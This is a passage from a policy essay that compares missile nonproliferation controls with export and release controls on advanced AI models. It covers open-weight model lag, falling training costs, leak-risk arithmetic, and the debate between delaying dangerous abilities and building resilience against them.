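| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement is possible with close inspections, which reveal few other secrets | Agreement is hardest, because inspectors must look closely and would learn too much |

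Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on modern weapons technologies and found strong support for it.

Complete missiles belong near the top left of the table. An M-11 on its launcher has no plausible civilian use, and few businesses depend on the nearest civilian equivalent, the space rocket. Missile parts and materials are harder to tell from civilian goods and more common in ordinary industry. China largely stopped exporting complete missiles while the trade in parts continued, which fits this difference.

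A general AI model belongs at the bottom right. People can use the same weights to find software flaws to repair or to exploit, and banks, schools and armies may all use the model. The theory therefore predicts that the United States and China will find it very hard to agree on mutually verifiable limits on general models.

The prediction is less discouraging for export controls than it first appears, because the theory is about arms control agreements that states need to verify. The MTCR has lasted almost 40 years without inspections, and a promise not to publish a model would not need inspectors either. Some models are also more like missiles than others. A model trained only to design viruses would be easier to identify than a general model, and few businesses would need it.

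### What missile controls achieved without China

Spector wrote in 2018 that the world had suppressed "to a remarkable degree" the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. He counted ten states with both powerful missiles and nuclear or chemical weapons, while the great majority of states had neither. This happened even though China, a major supplier, was outside the MTCR.

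The Condor II was one of the clearest successes of missile controls. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing this solid-fuel missile, with a planned range of about 1,000 km, and relied on West European companies for much of the technology. West Germany and Italy, two of the MTCR's founders, had authority over some of those companies. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, also wanted better relations with Washington. The joint project ended in 1990.

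Taiwan abandoned a satellite rocket with possible military uses the same year. Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up its own in 1994. Spector also counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11s to Pakistan as a success, but the United States later found that China did send them.

The controls did much less to stop countries that badly wanted missiles. In Spector's view, the most serious setbacks were the expansion of missile forces in Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, all outside the regime at the time. North Korea obtained Soviet-designed Scuds from Egypt, learned to copy them and began selling missiles to other countries, including Iran. By 2018 it had tested a missile that could fly about 8,000 km, far enough to reach the western United States.

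China's membership might have slowed these programmes, because Chinese companies supplied parts and materials to several of them. It would not have stopped the cooperation between North Korea and Iran, which Spector describes as largely beyond the reach of export controls.

Three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and Alberque and Wright counted 23 in 2021. Over those years, many countries learned to make solid fuel, small jet engines and precise guidance systems. Alberque and Wright credit the MTCR with delaying the spread of missiles and raising costs, but say it failed to substantially resolve the concerns that led to its creation.

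It is hard to know how much of the delay the regime caused. The countries that stopped mostly wanted something from the West or felt safer than before, while those that continued mostly faced enemies they hoped to deter. The controls probably mattered most when the buyer depended on members' goods and already had some reason to stop. In those cases the controls may have caused years of delay, much more than AI controls are likely to cause.

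### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how soon a new ability becomes available to everyone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap on 3 December 2026 using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored at a level that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

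Other measures give similar results. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The real gap may be wider, because developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as wide as the public tests suggest. If the same correction applies to Raschka's figure, open models are about six months behind. Developers of closed models may also have reached the same level earlier with models they did not release.

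For misuse, how far open models lag behind closed ones in particular dangerous abilities matters more than how far they lag in general ability. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

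In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Their tests differed from AISI's, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened again. Neither study covered biology, where the lag could be quite different.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

The MTCR's limits describe a fixed level of capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, applied the same idea to AI. She distinguished a policy aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, from one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox.

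Developers spend more and more to train the best model, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. A government can therefore watch the few companies able to train the next frontier model, but to keep a fixed ability from spreading, it has to watch more companies every year.

Data published with Edwards and Emberson's study illustrate the fall. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 computing operations to train. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May took about 4.0 × 10^24, roughly an eighth as many, and the two models' overall scores were almost identical. The estimates are uncertain, and they leave out any benefit DeepSeek got from studying or copying earlier models, which is one reason the second developer needs less computing.

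Controls that count computing operations can miss capable models. The American rule of 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is also one of the tests in China's draft. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of that threshold, but scored within two points of GPT-5, OpenAI's best model five months earlier. A threshold low enough to catch such models would also catch many harmless ones.

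Running a model also gets cheaper. AISI compared the cost, at advertised prices, of hacking tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could both complete reliably. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. V4-Pro, which came out about five months later and had similar skills on these tasks, cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. The difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 was much smaller, $15.17 against $6.12.

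Cheaper hardware also puts models within reach of more people. An August 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A government can hardly keep track of everyone who owns such a card.

### How much delay a control could buy

Suppose, in another invented example, that two rivals each hold a dangerous model and refuse to publish it. Each month there is a 5% chance that somebody steals or leaks a given model's weights and posts them online, and the two models' risks are independent. The chance that one model gets through a year without a leak is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The chance that both do is 0.54², or about 29%.

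A single leak can be much worse with a model than with a missile. When China sold M-11s to Pakistan, no other country got any. Stolen model weights also help only one group if the thief keeps them private, but once they are posted online anyone can get them, and the rivals' restraint no longer limits the model's spread.

Restraint also ends when a third supplier publishes an equally capable model. If that happens after T months, the average number of leak-free months before then is 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ. The table gives the results for two levels of security.

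| Months until a third supplier catches up | Average delay with a 5% monthly chance of a leak | Average delay with a 2.5% monthly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 | 5.0 months | 5.5 months |
| 12 | 8.7 months | 10.2 months |
| 24 | 13.5 months | 17.8 months |

If a third supplier is six months away, halving the chance of a leak adds only two weeks. Persuading that supplier to wait another six months adds almost four months. Better security adds more time when the third supplier is further behind.

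Raschka's figures suggest how much restraint by China alone might currently delay the spread of advanced AI. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese developer had published a model better than Ergo, the public would have been about 84 days further behind. American restraint alone would not have changed which open model was best, because that model was Chinese.

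Joint restraint would last until a developer in another country, perhaps Mistral in France, caught up. Raschka's comparison does not show when that would happen, and it might happen sooner once American and Chinese developers had left the market for open models. The United States would also have to restrict its own companies, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

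### Using the delay or relying on resilience

Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but she opposes trying to keep it from them indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that AI controls would similarly become more intrusive and less effective as AI with a given ability became cheaper.

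She proposes using the time between a closed model's release and the spread of its abilities as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to improve security at power and water companies, build new defensive software and plan for recovery. To guard against biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens.

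Toner therefore supports limited delay. She thinks it is useful for companies to keep their newest models private for months or years before comparable open models appear. This buffer can begin earlier if testers recognise that an ability is coming. By early 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner thought the buffer for that ability had already begun.

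Others had made similar arguments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warned that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. It called for adaptation to complement existing controls. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposed AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual, from phishing emails to dangerous DNA designs.

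The case for making resilience the main policy has since grown stronger. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect advanced AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, heavy spending and even military confrontation. Those controls were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but a trained AI model has no equivalent ingredient.

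The slow pace at which organisations change can also support the case for delay. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers will be exposed for most of that time to attackers who can download a new model today. Kapoor and colleagues' argument favours resilience over denial more clearly if attackers face the same obstacles as defenders. That may be true of a terrorist group that has to set up a laboratory, but it is less true of an experienced gang of hackers.

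### The case for controls on cyber and biological abilities

Some people who favour controls reply that attackers adapt faster than defenders. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quoted Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that a ransomware crew can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face credits an open model with helping to defend his company, but Papadatos thought Delangue overstated how much such models help defenders.

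The release of GLM-5.3 tested these claims. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such hacking skills spread. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had changed in the month since its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked.

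Weeks later, researchers disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He expects a period of expensive repairs, but not a collapse of public infrastructure.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what a leak of Mythos would have done. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 for cyber skills and Mythos Preview at 165. Defenders also had several months to prepare before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the lack of an early disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay helped. Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it does not show that an earlier release would have been harmless.

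The evidence that open models can help attackers is clearer. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to the browser's users. These fixes revealed the flaws they repaired. For each of six Firefox releases, the model produced a working attack at a cost of about $1,000. An attacker would still have had to lure a victim to a malicious website. Delivering updates faster would reduce this danger whichever model an attacker used.

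A delay of a few months can help against cyberattacks if defenders get the best models first and use the time to repair software. Denial supports resilience by giving defenders a head start, which lasts only while attackers lack the same model. Toner makes a related point, but warns that better models do not protect anyone until organisations put the new defences in place.

The case for denial is stronger for biological attacks. Nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new virus, and nobody can undo an epidemic. Vaccines, stockpiles and monitoring systems can take years to prepare, so a buffer of a few months is too short for most of them. Controls on biological abilities would also have little effect on ordinary users.

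Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose strategy Toner was answering, want governments to deny terrorists such abilities indefinitely. This is unlikely to work permanently, however dangerous the abilities are, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time. But Toner admits her own approach might fail if AI advances very quickly, if several threats arrive together or if a new technique suddenly makes published models more dangerous. She also thinks many supporters of nonproliferation really want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

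### Controls that survive the comparison

Controls on advanced chips share most of the features that made missile controls workable. Toner thinks they are a realistic way to limit how many developers can train frontier models, but useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement. They therefore affect who reaches a dangerous capability first, but do little to stop it from spreading later.

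Providers can also control access through an API by refusing requests and closing accounts, but this keeps an ability from third parties only until an open model offers the same one. By AISI's figures, that took four to seven months for cyber skills in mid-2026.

Developers could test each new model for specific biological and cyber abilities and delay publishing its weights only if it exceeded an agreed level. The delay would need an end date or a regular review, because once another supplier has published an equally dangerous model, a developer that keeps waiting loses customers and protects nobody. The United States does not yet have such a rule for its own companies. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

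A ban on specialised attack tools, such as the one in China's draft on malicious code, is easier to apply than a limit on general models, because few legitimate businesses need such tools. But the ban becomes less useful as general models gain the same abilities.

For biological weapons, the closest equivalent to a missile control applies to materials and services instead of AI models. Someone who has used AI to design a virus may still need to order DNA from a company, which can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. The order leaves a record, and copying a model's weights does not produce the DNA. Screening can work whichever model the customer used, including one that leaked years earlier.
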